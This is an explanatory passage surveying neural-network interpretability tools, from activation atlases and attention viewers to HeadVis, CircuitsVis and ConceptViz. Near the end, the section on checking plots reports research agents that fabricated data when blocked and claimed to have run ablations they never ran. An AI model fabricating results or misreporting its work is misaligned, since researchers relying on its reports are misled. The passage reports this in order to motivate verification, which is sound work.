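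The map suggested that pasting one object into a photograph could change the network's answer, which anyone with a photo editor could test. Pasting a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale changed the top answer to "great white shark", and a larger baseball changed it to "baseball". Pasting noodles into a photograph of a frying pan was less effective at pushing the answer towards "wok", which fits the map, where the noodle icons lay closer to the middle.

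Individual examples like these are easy to cherry-pick, so they ran a larger test. For each pair of classes, they tried ten patches on 1,000 training images of the original class. About 2 in 5 images switched to the target class. Choosing the best of the four corners and the most effective patch size for each image raised this to about 1 in 2. They also compared each patch with a patch of random noise to check that it wasn't just covering up evidence for the original class.

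Choosing the corner raised the success rate only slightly. If the four corners had been independent attempts with a 40 percent chance each, at least one would have succeeded 87 percent of the time. Success must therefore depend mostly on the photograph and the patch rather than the patch's position. The test is good evidence that the associations are real, at least in this one network. It is weaker evidence for the atlas as a search tool, because a random-noise patch doesn't measure how well people would do by guessing. Carter and colleagues thought that a different approach would probably find such patches more systematically, and that patches optimized by computer work far more reliably. They claimed that the atlas revealed these patches before they knew to look for them.

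### What the catalogues hide

Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues used GoogLeNet because its neurons seemed unusually meaningful, for reasons they didn't understand. Microscope concentrated on models that interpretability researchers already studied often. These choices make sense for demonstrating a method, but people who browse such collections will probably overestimate how readable neural networks are in general.

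Settings are also a problem, because a unit's picture depends heavily on them. A Lucid user can try several, but a catalogue visitor sees what its makers chose to compute. Nobody can tune the settings by hand for each of hundreds of thousands of neurons. The Next Web's *Check out these gorgeous visualizations of popular neural networks* (2020) quotes OpenAI as saying that the models had "many model idiosyncrasies" and that making everything work smoothly was harder than one would expect.

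Another problem with the atlas is that its icons depict averages. Suppose a cell contained the activations (4, 0) from a dog's face and (0, 4) from a car. Their average is (2, 2), and its icon might mix fur with headlights, although no photograph in the sample produced that combination. UMAP should keep such different vectors apart, but it has to squeeze hundreds of dimensions into two, and a coarse grid makes mixing more likely. Carter and colleagues tried clustering algorithms, which guarantee that each average lies near a group of real activations. They went back to the grid because it allowed zooming and because the images from the clusters looked worse and were harder to interpret. Those reasons favor the atlas as an interface, but they also mean that the method was chosen partly for its pictures.

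Atlases are also hard to compare. Similar features appear in unrelated places in the atlases of two layers, and Carter and colleagues found it hard to learn anything by looking at atlases of two slightly different models. They thought this was one reason atlases weren't yet much help to people trying to improve a model.

### What came after Microscope

OpenAI's announcement of Microscope still linked to the site in August 2026, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced its closure, though the site may no longer load. Independent programmers have rebuilt parts of it. Youngjin Shin's *Feature Visualization* playground covers more than 1,500 InceptionV1 units. Another InceptionV1 site, with pages such as *conv2d0 · Channel 0*, pairs an optimized image with the ten training images that activate the neuron most, with a warning that these are evidence and "not definitive semantic labels". For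 CLIP, the *CLIP Microscope ImageNet Dataset* has Lucid images and up to 100 top photographs for each of 2,560 neurons.

Researchers have moved from neurons to the features of sparse autoencoders, which Microscope's neuron pages don't cover. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) trained autoencoders on the network's early layers and had to make new pictures with Lucent. To avoid showing only the strongest examples, it sampled images at random from ten equal intervals between zero and each feature's maximum activation. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) still cited Microscope, and named dashboards that show all the features at once as an important next step.

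Language models got such a catalogue sooner. Neuronpedia began as a game in which the public wrote explanations of neurons. In early 2024 it dropped the game to serve researchers, and *Announcing Neuronpedia* describes it as hosting sparse autoencoders with a dashboard for each feature. Its developers have since open-sourced the code, so other groups can run their own catalogues.

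## What do attention viewers show, and what do they leave out?

A catalogue like Microscope can give each neuron a page because a neuron outputs a single number at each position. An attention head computes a weight for every pair of tokens, which is much harder to fit on a page. Early viewers showed the weights for one sentence. Later ones added more sentences, then the queries and keys that produce the weights, and finally the features that contribute to them.

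### BertViz: one sentence at three scales

In 2017 Llion Jones wrote a viewer for Google's Tensor2Tensor library that overlays the attention patterns of a layer's heads. *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (Vig, 2019) presents BertViz, an extension of that viewer that works with GPT-2 and with BERT, whose tokens can attend to both earlier and later tokens.

BertViz's head view keeps Jones's design. It prints the sentence in two columns and draws lines from the attending tokens on the left to the tokens they attend to on the right. The colour of a line identifies the head, and its thickness shows the attention weight. The view is suited to examining what one head does with a given sentence. In GPT-2, Vig found some heads that attend to the previous word, others that spread their attention evenly over earlier words, and others that pick out list items, verbs or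 acronyms.

Vig also used the viewer to look for bias. Given "The doctor asked the nurse a question. She", GPT-2 continued as though the nurse were speaking. When "He" replaced "She", it continued as though the doctor were speaking. In one head, "She" attended strongly to "nurse", while "He" attended more to "doctor". Vig suggested that this could help developers find and control a source of bias. That is plausible, but he didn't report changing the head to see how the continuation was affected.

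The model view helps a user decide which heads to look at. BERT-Large has 24 layers of 16 heads, so each input produces 384 attention patterns, which the model view shows as a grid of thumbnails with one row per layer. Someone studying how BERT recognizes paraphrases would want heads that connect one sentence to the other. These heads are easy to spot because their thumbnails look cross-hatched.

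The neuron view shows how a head arrives at a weight. A neuron here is one entry of the query or key vector, and the view multiplies the two vectors entry by entry before adding up the results. In the toy sentence "The cat sat down", "down" had a score of 3 against "cat" and 1 against "sat". With made-up vectors of three entries, the view would show something like this:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Score |
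|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query of "down" | 2 | −1 | 0.5 | |
| Key of "cat" | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | |
| Query × key | 3 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Key of "sat" | 0 | −1 | 0 | |
| Query × key | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Neuron 1 accounts for the attention to "cat", and neuron 2 for the attention to "sat". Vig applied this view to a GPT-2 head whose attention fades with distance. Nearly all its query vectors looked the same, which suggested that the head ignores the content of the text. A handful of neurons seemed to cause the fading. Vig proposed editing those neurons to make the model attend to text further back, for example in scientific texts, but he didn't try it.

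None of the three views shows the value vectors, as Vig acknowledged. In the toy example, BertViz would draw the thickest line from "down" to "cat", even though more information reaches "down" from "The".

### Comparing a head with many sentences

A pattern in one sentence may not hold in the next, so Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, measured attention in GPT-2's 144 heads on 10,000 sentences from Wikipedia. On average, 57 percent of the attention went to the first token of the sentence, and for some heads the figure was above 97 percent. They called this null attention, because tokens seemed to attend there by default when nothing in the sentence was relevant to the head. Many of the thickest lines in a BertViz drawing of GPT-2 therefore show null attention and mean very little.

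Vig and Belinkov also measured how often each head's attention connects words with a grammatical dependency, such as a verb and its object. Head 11 in layer 4 had the top score, 0.42. This head attends to the previous token almost regardless of the text, and adjacent tokens in this corpus have a 42 percent chance of sharing a dependency. Its score is therefore what one would expect from position alone, and isn't evidence that the head specializes in grammar. They noticed this because they had also measured how much each head's attention pattern varies between sentences, and this head's pattern varied least.

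Ranking sentences by their largest attention weight showed what else the heads respond to. One head attended from a comma to the place name before it, presumably to help predict the state or country that comes next. Most heads captured several types of pattern.

*Dodrio* (Wang, Turko and Chau, 2021) tried to make such measurements visible at a glance by drawing each head as a circle. Blue means that the head's attention matches grammatical dependencies, red means that it matches the words that matter most for meaning, and a larger circle means a more important head. The grammar score is the head's accuracy on whichever type of dependency it predicts best. A head that always attends to a neighbouring word could score well on any dependency whose words are usually adjacent, so a blue circle may only reflect word position.

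The size of the circles in Dodrio can mislead in a similar way. By default, a circle's size shows the head's largest attention weight, averaged over the dataset, so null attention would make a head look important unless the calculation excludes it. In DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, every head scored close to 1, so all the circles had the same size. Wang and colleagues took this to mean that every head attends strongly to some tokens. They presented Dodrio as a source of hypotheses for quantitative experiments and hadn't yet studied whether it helped its users.

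exBERT instead searches a collection of annotated sentences for places where the model was in a similar state. Hoover, Strobelt and Gehrmann (2019), in *exBERT*, warned that reading attention patterns without understanding the vectors behind the attended tokens can lead to faulty interpretations. Their tool can search by a token's vector or by the outputs of selected heads. Those outputs include the values, so this search takes into account what a head copies as well as where it attends.

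In its main example, the exBERT paper hides the word "escape" in "The girl ran to a local pub to escape the din of her city" and searches the text of *The Wizard of Oz* for the 50 closest matches. Judging by the token's vector, BERT wasn't confident that the missing word was a verb until layer 6. Searching by the heads' outputs in layer 5 already returned mostly verbs, and in 18 of the 50 matches, the heads were attending to the verb's direct object. Heads 6 and 9 found these objects together, which no single head in that layer did alone, though they sometimes confused them with words like "the". Fifty matches from one novel are weak evidence, but this pattern wouldn't have been visible in a viewer that shows one head at a time.

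### AttentionViz: a map of queries and keys

*AttentionViz* (Yeh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) shows each head's attention across many sentences in a single picture. It computes every token's query and key in a head for 200 sentences, then places the roughly 10,000 resulting vectors on one map using t-SNE, UMAP or PCA. If a query lies close to a key, the attention between them should be strong.

This doesn't work on the raw vectors, because attention depends on the dot product and a dot product can be large between distant vectors. Queries and keys may also form two separate clouds. Yeh and colleagues fixed this with two changes that leave the attention weights exactly as they were. The first moves all the keys by the same vector $t$, so that the two clouds share a centre:

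$$q_i \cdot (k_j - t) = q_i \cdot k_j - q_i \cdot t$$

The last term is the same for every key, so it lowers all of a query's scores by the same amount, which doesn't change the softmax weights. In the toy sentence, the scores 0, 3, 1 and 0 might become −2, 1, −1 and −2. The exponentials are now 0.14, 2.72, 0.37 and 0.14, and the weights are still 0.04, 0.81, 0.11 and 0.04. The other change multiplies every query by a constant $c$ and divides every key by it, which doesn't change any dot product. The tool uses the $c$ that makes distance track the dot product best, especially for nearby pairs.

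After these changes, the average rank correlation between distance and dot product was −0.938 for BERT and −0.792 for GPT-2, where −1 would mean that a closer pair always has a higher dot product. These figures seem to describe the vectors before the algorithm projects them into two dimensions, which adds further distortion. Even a perfect map would contain misleading neighbours, because a query can appear beside a key from a different sentence, which it can never attend to.

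Many heads have maps with a recognizable shape. Some BERT heads in layer 3 form spirals, with tokens from the start of a sentence on the outside and later ones further in. These heads attend to the next token. In heads whose maps consist of small clumps, attention often depends even more strictly on token position. Where queries and keys overlap heavily, tokens usually attend to themselves or to other copies of the same word. In a vision transformer, one head arranged image patches by brightness and another by hue.

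The maps also helped Yeh and colleagues find unexpected patterns. One was GPT-2's null attention, which surprised all the experts they interviewed. Another was an early head of a vision transformer in which each patch attended only to itself. They then compared that head's query and key matrices and found a correlation of 0.94, so the head had learned nearly the same transformation twice. This is a good use of a map because the conclusion rests on the weights rather than the picture.

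One of the experts admired the spirals in AttentionViz but asked, "How do I know if I can trust what I see?" The tool lets users draw the actual attention lines over the map, which helps them check a suspicion about a particular pair. It doesn't display value vectors, and Yeh and colleagues said it wasn't clear how to add them.

### HeadVis: from weights to features

HeadVis, which Luger and colleagues at Anthropic released in May 2026, combines most of these ideas and adds a way to explain individual attention weights.

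The user starts with a scatter plot in which each point is an attention head, and chooses the quantities on the axes. One option is the induction score, which measures how much a head behaves like an induction head. Induction heads help the model continue a repeated sequence by attending to whatever followed the current token the last time it appeared. Heads with extreme scores are often the ones doing something understandable.

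Selecting a head brings up texts in ten groups, ordered by the strongest attention weight in each text, so the user can look beyond the top examples. The shade of each token shows the largest weight it gives to any other token, and a key press switches to the largest weight it receives. Hovering over a token shows which tokens it attends to. Luger and colleagues' published code ignores the first position when it computes these maximums, which keeps null attention from colouring every token.

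The next display is a projection plot of the token pairs between which the head copies the most. It collects the query, key and output vectors for each pair, then plots each of the three sets with PCA, which finds the directions in which the vectors vary most. If the points form separate clusters, the head may perform several distinct functions. Luger and colleagues treat the clusters as a source of hypotheses, because clusters can differ in ways that don't affect attention, and PCA can drop dimensions that contain real differences.

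The last step uses a method from Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. Once a sparse autoencoder has split the vectors of two tokens into features, the score between the tokens becomes a sum over pairs of features:

$$q_i \cdot k_j \approx \sum_{a,b} f_a(x_i)\, f_b(x_j)\; (W_Q d_a) \cdot (W_K d_b)$$

The approximation leaves out terms for the autoencoder's constant and its errors. Each remaining term multiplies the activation of feature $a$ on the attending token, the activation of feature $b$ on the attended token, and a measure of how well the head's weights match the two features. If the activations are 2 and 3 and the match is 0.8, the pair adds 4.8 to the attention score. HeadVis lists the pairs with the largest terms. It also breaks down the OV circuit into pairs, each with one feature on the attended token and one that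 the head writes.

In one Claude Haiku 3.5 attention head, the word "gleam" in a poem attends to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" hasn't appeared before. The two features that contribute most to this attention are one for an "ea" sound at the end of a line and one for a line break after an "ee" sound. The OV circuit then copies the line break, as in ordinary induction, so this is an induction head that matches sounds instead of words. The attention pattern alone would have suggested this only to a reader who thought of rhyme.

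These pairs explain a token's score but don't fully explain its weight, which also depends on the scores of every other token in the text. Kamath and colleagues had no automatic way to find which of those other tokens mattered. A head that attends to one kind of token when it is present and to another kind otherwise would be hard to recognize from single pairs.

### Heads that do more than their first task suggested

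Luger and colleagues re-examined heads that earlier work had studied on narrow tasks. One came from *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), which investigated how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The head attends from one line break to the previous one and helps compute the line's width.

On ordinary text, the same head also joins the pieces of words that the tokenizer has split, attending from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". It does the same for years, attending from "776" to "1" when the tokenizer splits 1776. The three behaviours accounted for most of the examples and formed separate clusters in the plots of queries, keys and outputs. Luger and colleagues were fairly confident that the head is polysemantic, but they didn't try the decisive test, which would be to replace it with three heads that each do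 one job.

A polysemantic neuron passes on a single number, so later layers need other neurons to tell its meanings apart. A polysemantic head, however, can write each behaviour in a different direction, so later layers could distinguish the behaviours from that head's output alone.

The description of the years behaviour was still wrong for some years. When the researchers tried different years in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. Years from 1987 to 1999 are split in the same way, and nothing in the attention patterns or the pairs of features suggested that they would behave differently. Luger and colleagues do not explain the cutoff.

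Another head had seemed to specialize in multiple-choice questions. Kamath and colleagues asked Haiku when the Second World War ended and gave it three years to choose from. They found that certain heads matched a feature for "about to answer a multiple-choice question" with a feature for "correct answer". To check this, they weakened the "correct answer" feature on the right option and added it to a wrong one, and the changes in the model's answers supported their account.

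None of the examples that activate this head most are multiple-choice questions, which are rare in ordinary text, and its projection plots show one continuous cloud. Luger and colleagues therefore looked at which features are similar to "correct answer" under the head's key weights. They found other features that mark some content as relevant, including features from contexts with no questions in them. These features are nearly unrelated in the model's own vectors, but the head's weights make them similar. Their best guess is that the head has one general job, finding the thing the model is about to mention. They weren't fully convinced, because they couldn't state that job precisely enough to test it on every example.

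### When the visible token isn't what the head reads

The head that attends to the odd item out is the hardest of the four cases. An early clue was that "Knicks" attended to the basketball player Jason Kidd while "Nets" didn't, although Kidd is best known as a Net. The researchers then typed in their own sentences and found that "Madrid" attended to Messi rather than Modrić, who played for Real Madrid.

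On the 185 test sentences about cities, the head picks out the foreign city 98 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for a random guess. The head's weights explain this accuracy. Luger and colleagues compared the head's query for each country with its keys for various cities, after subtracting the average of each. The cosine similarity, which runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones, averaged −0.47 for a country's own cities and 0.01 for others. Before the head's weights are applied, the similarity between a country and its own cities is 0.17, so the weights change it from positive to negative.

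The same rule helped to explain the puzzling attention weight in the text about a trip to Zambia, which ran from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to "a", in "we've had a real laugh". The strongest pair of features matched Ivory Coast with Zambia, so a Zambian feature was active on "a". Luger and colleagues found an earlier head that could have put it there. That head attends from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and writes Zambian features onto "a". The odd-one-out head was responding to this information, which no drawing of the tokens could have shown. Hoover and colleagues' 2019 warning applies almost word for word.

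The fall from 0.87 to 0.08 when "Zambia" replaced "Ivory Coast" exaggerates the effect, because 0.87 is an unusually high starting point. "Lusaka", Zambia's capital, gave 0.10, but when Luger and colleagues tried the other 51 African countries, the median weight was 0.27. The fair comparison is therefore about 0.27 for a typical foreign country against 0.08 for Zambia. This still supports the rule, but the effect is much smaller than the original pair suggests.

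Luger and colleagues conclude that a head's behaviour on the full range of text rarely matches what a narrow task suggests. They also doubt that the head is the right unit to study. Some behaviours may be spread over several heads, as the handling of direct objects seemed to be in exBERT, but Luger and colleagues know of no confirmed example in a real language model.

In June 2026, Neuronpedia began hosting HeadVis for 37 models, with dashboards for more than 36,000 heads. In *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, Lin and Chanin (2026) demonstrate it on a small Qwen model with 192 heads, ranking the heads by induction score and opening one that attends to earlier copies of a beetle's Latin name. Neuronpedia also ranks heads by attention to the previous token, attention to the token itself, and how widely they spread their attention. Every head has its own link, as neurons did on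 Microscope.

All the hosted examples come from one public text collection, so a head that matters mainly in conversations with a chatbot may look inactive or be misdescribed. Anthropic's published code also omits the ranking of all heads by their attention between a chosen pair of tokens, and users have to write a server to enter their own sentences. The work on the odd-one-out head needed both the ranking and the custom sentences.

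## How does an interactive display get into a Python notebook?

HeadVis runs in a web browser, while the language models it displays run in Python. Most researchers run these models from notebooks such as Jupyter or Google Colab, which show each cell of code with its result underneath. The notebook is a web page, but its code runs in a separate program called the kernel, often on another computer with a GPU. The kernel therefore has to send any interactive display to the page.

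Python has the libraries for training and running neural networks, but HTML, CSS and JavaScript are much better for interactive graphics. The notes on Anthropic's *PySvelte*, a 2021 library for putting such graphics in Python notebooks, call this "an awkward mismatch". Using only Python or only the web languages is a serious handicap, and working in both at once is difficult.

### One call, step by step

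The simplest solution is a Python function that writes a small piece of web page. CircuitsVis, the library that took over from PySvelte, works this way. TransformerLens' *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, a tutorial for a Python library that reads and changes the internal values of language models, includes the code that one CircuitsVis call generates. For the attention pattern of "The cat sat down", the steps are:

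1. Python runs the model and keeps one head's weights as an array of 4 rows and 4 columns. CircuitsVis expects a dimension for the heads as well, so the user reshapes this to 1 × 4 × 4.
2. The function converts the tokens and the array to JSON, a text format that Python and JavaScript can both read:

```json
{"tokens": ["The", "cat", "sat", "down"],
 "attention": [[[1.00, 0, 0, 0],
                [0.73, 0.27, 0, 0],
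                [0.09, 0.67, 0.24, 0],
                [0.04, 0.81, 0.11, 0.04]]]}
```

3. It puts this text into a piece of HTML that contains an empty box with a random name and a short script. The script tells the browser to fetch the drawing code from a content delivery network, a group of public servers that hold copies of files.
4. The kernel sends the HTML to the notebook, which places it under the cell.
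5. The browser runs the script, which draws the attention pattern in the empty box.

From then on, the display doesn't use Python. When the user hovers over a token, the browser redraws the picture from the numbers it already has, so the display keeps working after the kernel stops. But the user can't edit the sentence in the display and get new weights, because the HTML can't send messages back to the kernel.

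Jupyter widgets can send such messages. A widget consists of two programs, one in the kernel and one in the browser, so dragging a slider can change a Python variable and running a cell can move the slider. According to *Any notebook served*, a paper on the widget toolkit anywidget, widgets were hard to build because each notebook platform loaded the browser half differently. The standard template for a new widget had more than 50 files, and on a shared server an administrator had to install the browser half. With anywidget, the kernel supplies both halves from a single Python package, and the halves can exchange data in binary form instead of JSON. A talk at the scientific Python conference SciPy (2026) demonstrated selecting points on a scatter plot with the mouse and getting them back as a Python value. A researcher could use this to circle a cluster of activations and analyse it in the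 next cell.

### PySvelte

Svelte is a framework for writing web components, which are reusable pieces of a page that draw whatever data they receive. With PySvelte, a researcher could write a component in a file called `Hello.svelte` and immediately call it from Python with `pysvelte.Hello(name="World")`. PySvelte converted NumPy arrays, the usual Python format for tables of numbers, into a similar kind of array in JavaScript. Each component could also have a companion Python file that checked the data before sending it.

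Anthropic wanted researchers who knew nothing about the web to be able to use displays their colleagues made. Researchers could also publish a display as a standalone page with one more call, and by default PySvelte could announce new pages on Slack.

People outside Anthropic found PySvelte harder to use. It compiled components on the user's machine, which required Node, a program that runs JavaScript outside a browser, and it had no setup file for Python's package installer. To publish, users first had to write their own `config.py` for their storage systems. The open-source version included only one real display, for attention patterns, and Anthropic warned in capital letters that the library was "totally unsupported". Anthropic archived the code on 23 December 2021. The TransformerLens notebook kept PySvelte only as a backup, with commands for installing a different version of Node to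 make PySvelte run faster.

### CircuitsVis

TransformerLensOrg's *CircuitsVis*, credited to Alan Cooney and Neel Nanda, dates from November 2022. Its components use React, another web framework, and each has a short Python function that calls it. The main improvement for users is that they only need to install a small Python package, without Node, because the developers compile the components once for each release and put them on a content delivery network.

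The drawback is that the notebook depends on a remote server, so a reader without an internet connection sees an empty box. The TransformerLens notebook loads its drawing code from an address with no version number, so a saved notebook will load the newest release, which may draw things differently or fail.

The attention display shows a small grid for each head beside the text, and the user can hover over a head or token, or click to lock it. The notebook's example uses a 33-token sentence and the 12 heads in the first layer of GPT-2 Small. Another display, `colored_tokens`, takes a list of tokens and a list of numbers and shades each token by its number. It is useful for almost anything with one value per token, such as a neuron's activations or the model's prediction error.

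CircuitsVis still installs, but development seems to have nearly stopped. According to an index record from March 2025, the last change was in December 2024 and 15 issues were open. The Python package was at version 1.43.2 on PyPI's *Circuits Vis* page in early 2026, and the JavaScript package was at 1.43.3 on Pkg Stats' *circuitsvis* page in May 2026. A library this small may not need frequent changes, but people who rely on it may have to fix it themselves.

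### When the array is too large

The notebook's example has 12 × 33 × 33 = 13,068 weights, which is tiny. But the number of weights grows with the square of the text's length. For all 12 layers of GPT-2 Small and a text of 1,024 tokens, the total is

$$12 \times 12 \times 1{,}024 \times 1{,}024 \approx 151 \text{ million},$$

or 604 MB at 4 bytes each. JSON makes this worse because it spells out each number. Nearly half of the weights are zero, since tokens can't attend to later ones. At four characters for a zero and ten for any other weight, the text would take up a little over 1 GB.

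Browsers have failed on files of this size and smaller. The quantum-software company Classiq reported in *Optimizing Quantum Program Visualization* (2025) that browsers crashed while reading JSON objects of up to 1.2 GB. A user of the plotting library Plotly reported in the post *Opening a Large html* that a 207 MB plot failed to open in four different browsers.

The easiest remedy is to send less data. One layer's data takes up 50 MB and one head's about 4 MB, before conversion to text. For models too big for a single computer, even moving the data to the notebook is a problem. In *Garcon*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) described Anthropic's solution, in which the researcher writes a small function that runs on the model's server, at a chosen point inside the network, and saves only what the researcher needs. For example, to find a neuron's top-activating examples, the function keeps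 a running list of the ten strongest activations while millions of examples pass through. Elhage and colleagues say that returning every activation to the researcher would be orders of magnitude slower.

*Sparse storage.* HeadVis stores only some of the weights, either the largest few in each row or those above a threshold. Each stored weight needs a position, which HeadVis records as a single number. If $q$ is the attending token, $k$ the attended token and $n$ the length of the text, with counting from zero, then

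$$\text{index} = q \times n + k.$$

In the toy sentence, "down" is token 3 and "cat" is token 1, so the weight of 0.81 has index 3 × 4 + 1 = 13. To recover the pair, the browser divides 13 by 4, which gives 3 with a remainder of 1. For the text of 1,024 tokens, keeping only the ten largest weights in each row, with 4 bytes for each weight and 4 for its index, reduces the data for all 144 heads from 604 MB to about 12 MB.

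This works well for heads that attend to a few tokens at a time. If a head spreads its attention evenly over 1,000 tokens, the ten stored weights account for 1 percent of the total, and a threshold of 0.01 would remove them all. The viewer would show an almost blank pattern, and a user could easily conclude that the head does nothing.

HeadVis does its heavy computation in advance. An offline script runs the model over a dataset, computes the metrics for the scatter plot of heads, samples texts from each of the ten activation groups, and writes a separate file for each head. The browser loads only the file for the head the user opens. The lists of feature pairs that contribute to an attention score are stored in one file per pair of tokens. The page checks for this file first and requests the list from a server only if the file is missing, so Anthropic's public demo can show a few of these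 lists for Claude Haiku 3.5 without a live model. As on Microscope, though, visitors can see only what someone has already computed.

### Displays written by coding models

The HeadVis repository contains finished code for the browser, but its two Python files, the offline script and the server, are skeletons. Their functions contain only comments that specify exactly what each must produce. Luger and colleagues suggest giving these files to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, along with the name of a model and a dataset. Their sample request is for layers 5 and 8 of GPT-2 on a public collection of web text. Claude writes the model-specific code and runs the script. HeadVis leaves much more unwritten than PySvelte, whose users had to write their own `config.py`, but a coding model can now write the missing code.

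Luger and colleagues don't maintain HeadVis or accept contributions, so each group's copy will probably develop separately. The copies can still exchange data if they keep the same file format. Lin and Chanin offer Neuronpedia's attention-head data for download in HeadVis's format, so others don't have to run the models themselves. For diagrams of a model's computation, Neuronpedia publishes a formal description of the file format and a program that checks files against it, and it accepts diagrams made with any library.

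Shared plotting code still has the clear advantage that many people have used it, so someone would have noticed by now if CircuitsVis drew rows as columns. A display that a coding model has just written has had only one user, who may not know what the picture should look like.

### Checking that the plot is right

According to the HeadVis instructions, the browser code works as long as the files have the right structure, but such files can still have the wrong contents. Suppose a coding model swaps the two tokens in the index formula. The weight from "down" to "cat" then gets index 1 × 4 + 3 = 7 instead of 13. Index 7 is also valid, so the page will load and draw "cat" attending to "down". Similarly, HeadVis numbers its activation groups from 1 (weakest) to 10 (strongest), so a script that reversed them would present a head's weakest examples as its strongest.

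Simple tests catch some of these errors. Before any weights are dropped, each row of an attention pattern should add up to 1, and in a model that reads from left to right, no token should attend to a later one. A pattern with the swapped index fails the second test. PySvelte's companion files were a natural place for such tests because those files ran before the data left Python.

These tests can't show whether the numbers came from the experiment. *You and Your Research Agent*, an account by the interpretability company Goodfire of using AI agents that run notebooks, reports that agents sometimes made up data when a bug blocked them. One agent's justification was that it couldn't download the dataset, so it would draw the trend it expected to find. Agents also accepted results of 100 percent accuracy that were obviously due to errors. The speaker in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*,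 a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, described agents that claimed to have run ablation studies, which measure the effect of removing part of a model, when their code showed they hadn't.

Goodfire uses other models as critics, and GPT-5 once found a mistake in experiment code that Claude Sonnet 4 had written. The FAR.AI speaker's system reruns the experiments, but he said the field doesn't yet have tools to evaluate the agents that do the evaluating. Goodfire still regards human checking as the main bottleneck. It prefers notebooks partly because they keep the code next to the figure, so a reviewer can trace a plot back to the array it was made from.

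A stronger test is to use the new display on a case where the answer is known. One of Goodfire's agents searched a genomics model for interesting features and found a ribosomal RNA feature that human researchers had already reported in the same model. The TransformerLens notebook includes a suitable case for attention viewers. It runs GPT-2 Small on 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 again, and examines head 5 in layer 5, a strong induction head. Each token in the second half should attend mostly to the token 19 places back, which appears in the grid as a diagonal stripe. If the viewer has swapped rows and columns, the stripe will be on the wrong side of the main diagonal. If it counts layers from 1 instead of 0, the stripe will probably be missing.

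## What do debuggers and larger analysis systems add to a single picture?

A CircuitsVis plot stays fixed once the notebook has drawn it. Larger systems add linked views, which are several displays of the same data where selecting items in one updates the others. They also have built-in interventions, so a user who gets an idea from a picture can test it right away.

Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 film reviews correctly, and a projection plot of the reviews has a clump of 40 points off to one side. The plot alone doesn't show what these reviews have in common. If selecting points in the plot also selects the matching rows in a table of texts and a table of scores, circling the clump might reveal that all 40 reviews contain a question and that the classifier got only 22 of them right.

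Fast selection also makes it easy to find patterns that are due to luck. If each selection has a 5 percent chance of looking unusual by accident, a user who tries 20 unrelated selections has a 64 percent chance that at least one will. People who explore by clicking rarely count their attempts, so a pattern found this way needs to be checked on new data.

### The visual analytics tradition

Visual analytics is the study of how people analyse data with interactive displays. *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning* (Hohman, Kahng and colleagues, 2018) surveys the field's systems for neural networks, sorts them using six questions, and gives a made-up project as an example.

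| Question | Possible answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Why? | Understanding, debugging or comparing models, teaching | Understand what a model has learned |
| Who? | Developers, users of a model, non-experts | Developers |
| What? | Architecture, weights, single units, groups of neurons, summaries | Neuron activations in an image model |
| How? | Network diagrams, scatter plots, line charts, examples, experiments, attribution | t-SNE plot |
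| When? | During or after training | After training |
| Where? | Fields of application, research communities | Urban planning |

None of the six questions covers whether people who use a system reach correct conclusions, though Hohman and colleagues listed better studies of usability and usefulness among the field's open problems.

LSTMVis, from the same period, was built for recurrent networks, which read text one word at a time and update a list of numbers called the hidden state. The user selects a phrase, and the tool finds the entries of the hidden state that stay high throughout it. It then searches a large text collection for other phrases where the same entries are high and displays them next to annotations such as parts of speech. If the user selected a noun phrase and most of the matches are also noun phrases, those entries may track noun phrases. exBERT's corpus search, described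 earlier, applies the same idea to transformers.

Seq2Seq-Vis helped users debug translation models, ActiVis let engineers at Facebook compare activations across groups of inputs, and Summit combined the activations from all images in a class into a graph of the most important channels.

### ConceptViz: from a word to a feature

Sparse autoencoders have made searching harder because they produce so many features. The public autoencoders for Gemma-2-2b, a small Google language model, have 16,384 features for each of its 26 layers, or 425,984 in total. *ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) presents a system of six linked views for finding the features that represent a given concept, such as "plant".

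ConceptViz searches the short explanations that Neuronpedia stores for every feature, which GPT-4o-mini wrote from the feature's top-activating examples. An embedding model turns the user's query and each explanation into vectors, and the system ranks the features by how similar their explanation's vector is to the query's. It then ranks the layers by how many features each has in the top 10, the top 100 and the top 1,000, and recommends the layers with the best average of the three ranks.

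The system then draws one layer's features as a map, with the query marked by a red pin. Because the map uses the vectors of the explanations, two features are close together if GPT-4o-mini described them in similar words. The layout doesn't directly use the features' activations, so a feature with a bad explanation will be in the wrong place.

To catch bad explanations, Li and colleagues' system plots how strongly a feature fires on each sample text against how similar that text is to the feature's explanation. The made-up values below are for a feature described as "references to plants".

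| Text | Activation | Similarity to explanation | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| "She watered the plants" | 9 | 0.7 | The explanation fits |
| "The plant laid off 300 workers" | 8 | 0.2 | The explanation misses something |
| "Roses need full sun" | 1 | 0.6 | The explanation is too broad |
| "The train was late" | 0 | 0.1 | The explanation fits |

In Li and colleagues' main example, a user looking for plants chose layer 4 and opened feature 983, whose explanation mentions plants and related topics. One text with a high activation but a low similarity used "plant" to mean a factory, so the feature responds at least partly to the word itself. The user would probably have missed this on a page listing only the explanation and the strongest examples.

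The user then steered the model, which means adding a multiple of the feature's direction $d$ to the layer's activations $h$ while the model writes:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha d$$

The prompt was about walking into the most beautiful garden in the world. With a large positive $\alpha$, the continuation was full of botanical words. With $\alpha = 0$, it still described the garden but mentioned fewer plants, and with a negative $\alpha$ it described the surroundings and emotions instead. The user concluded that the feature relates to both the word "plant" and its botanical meaning.

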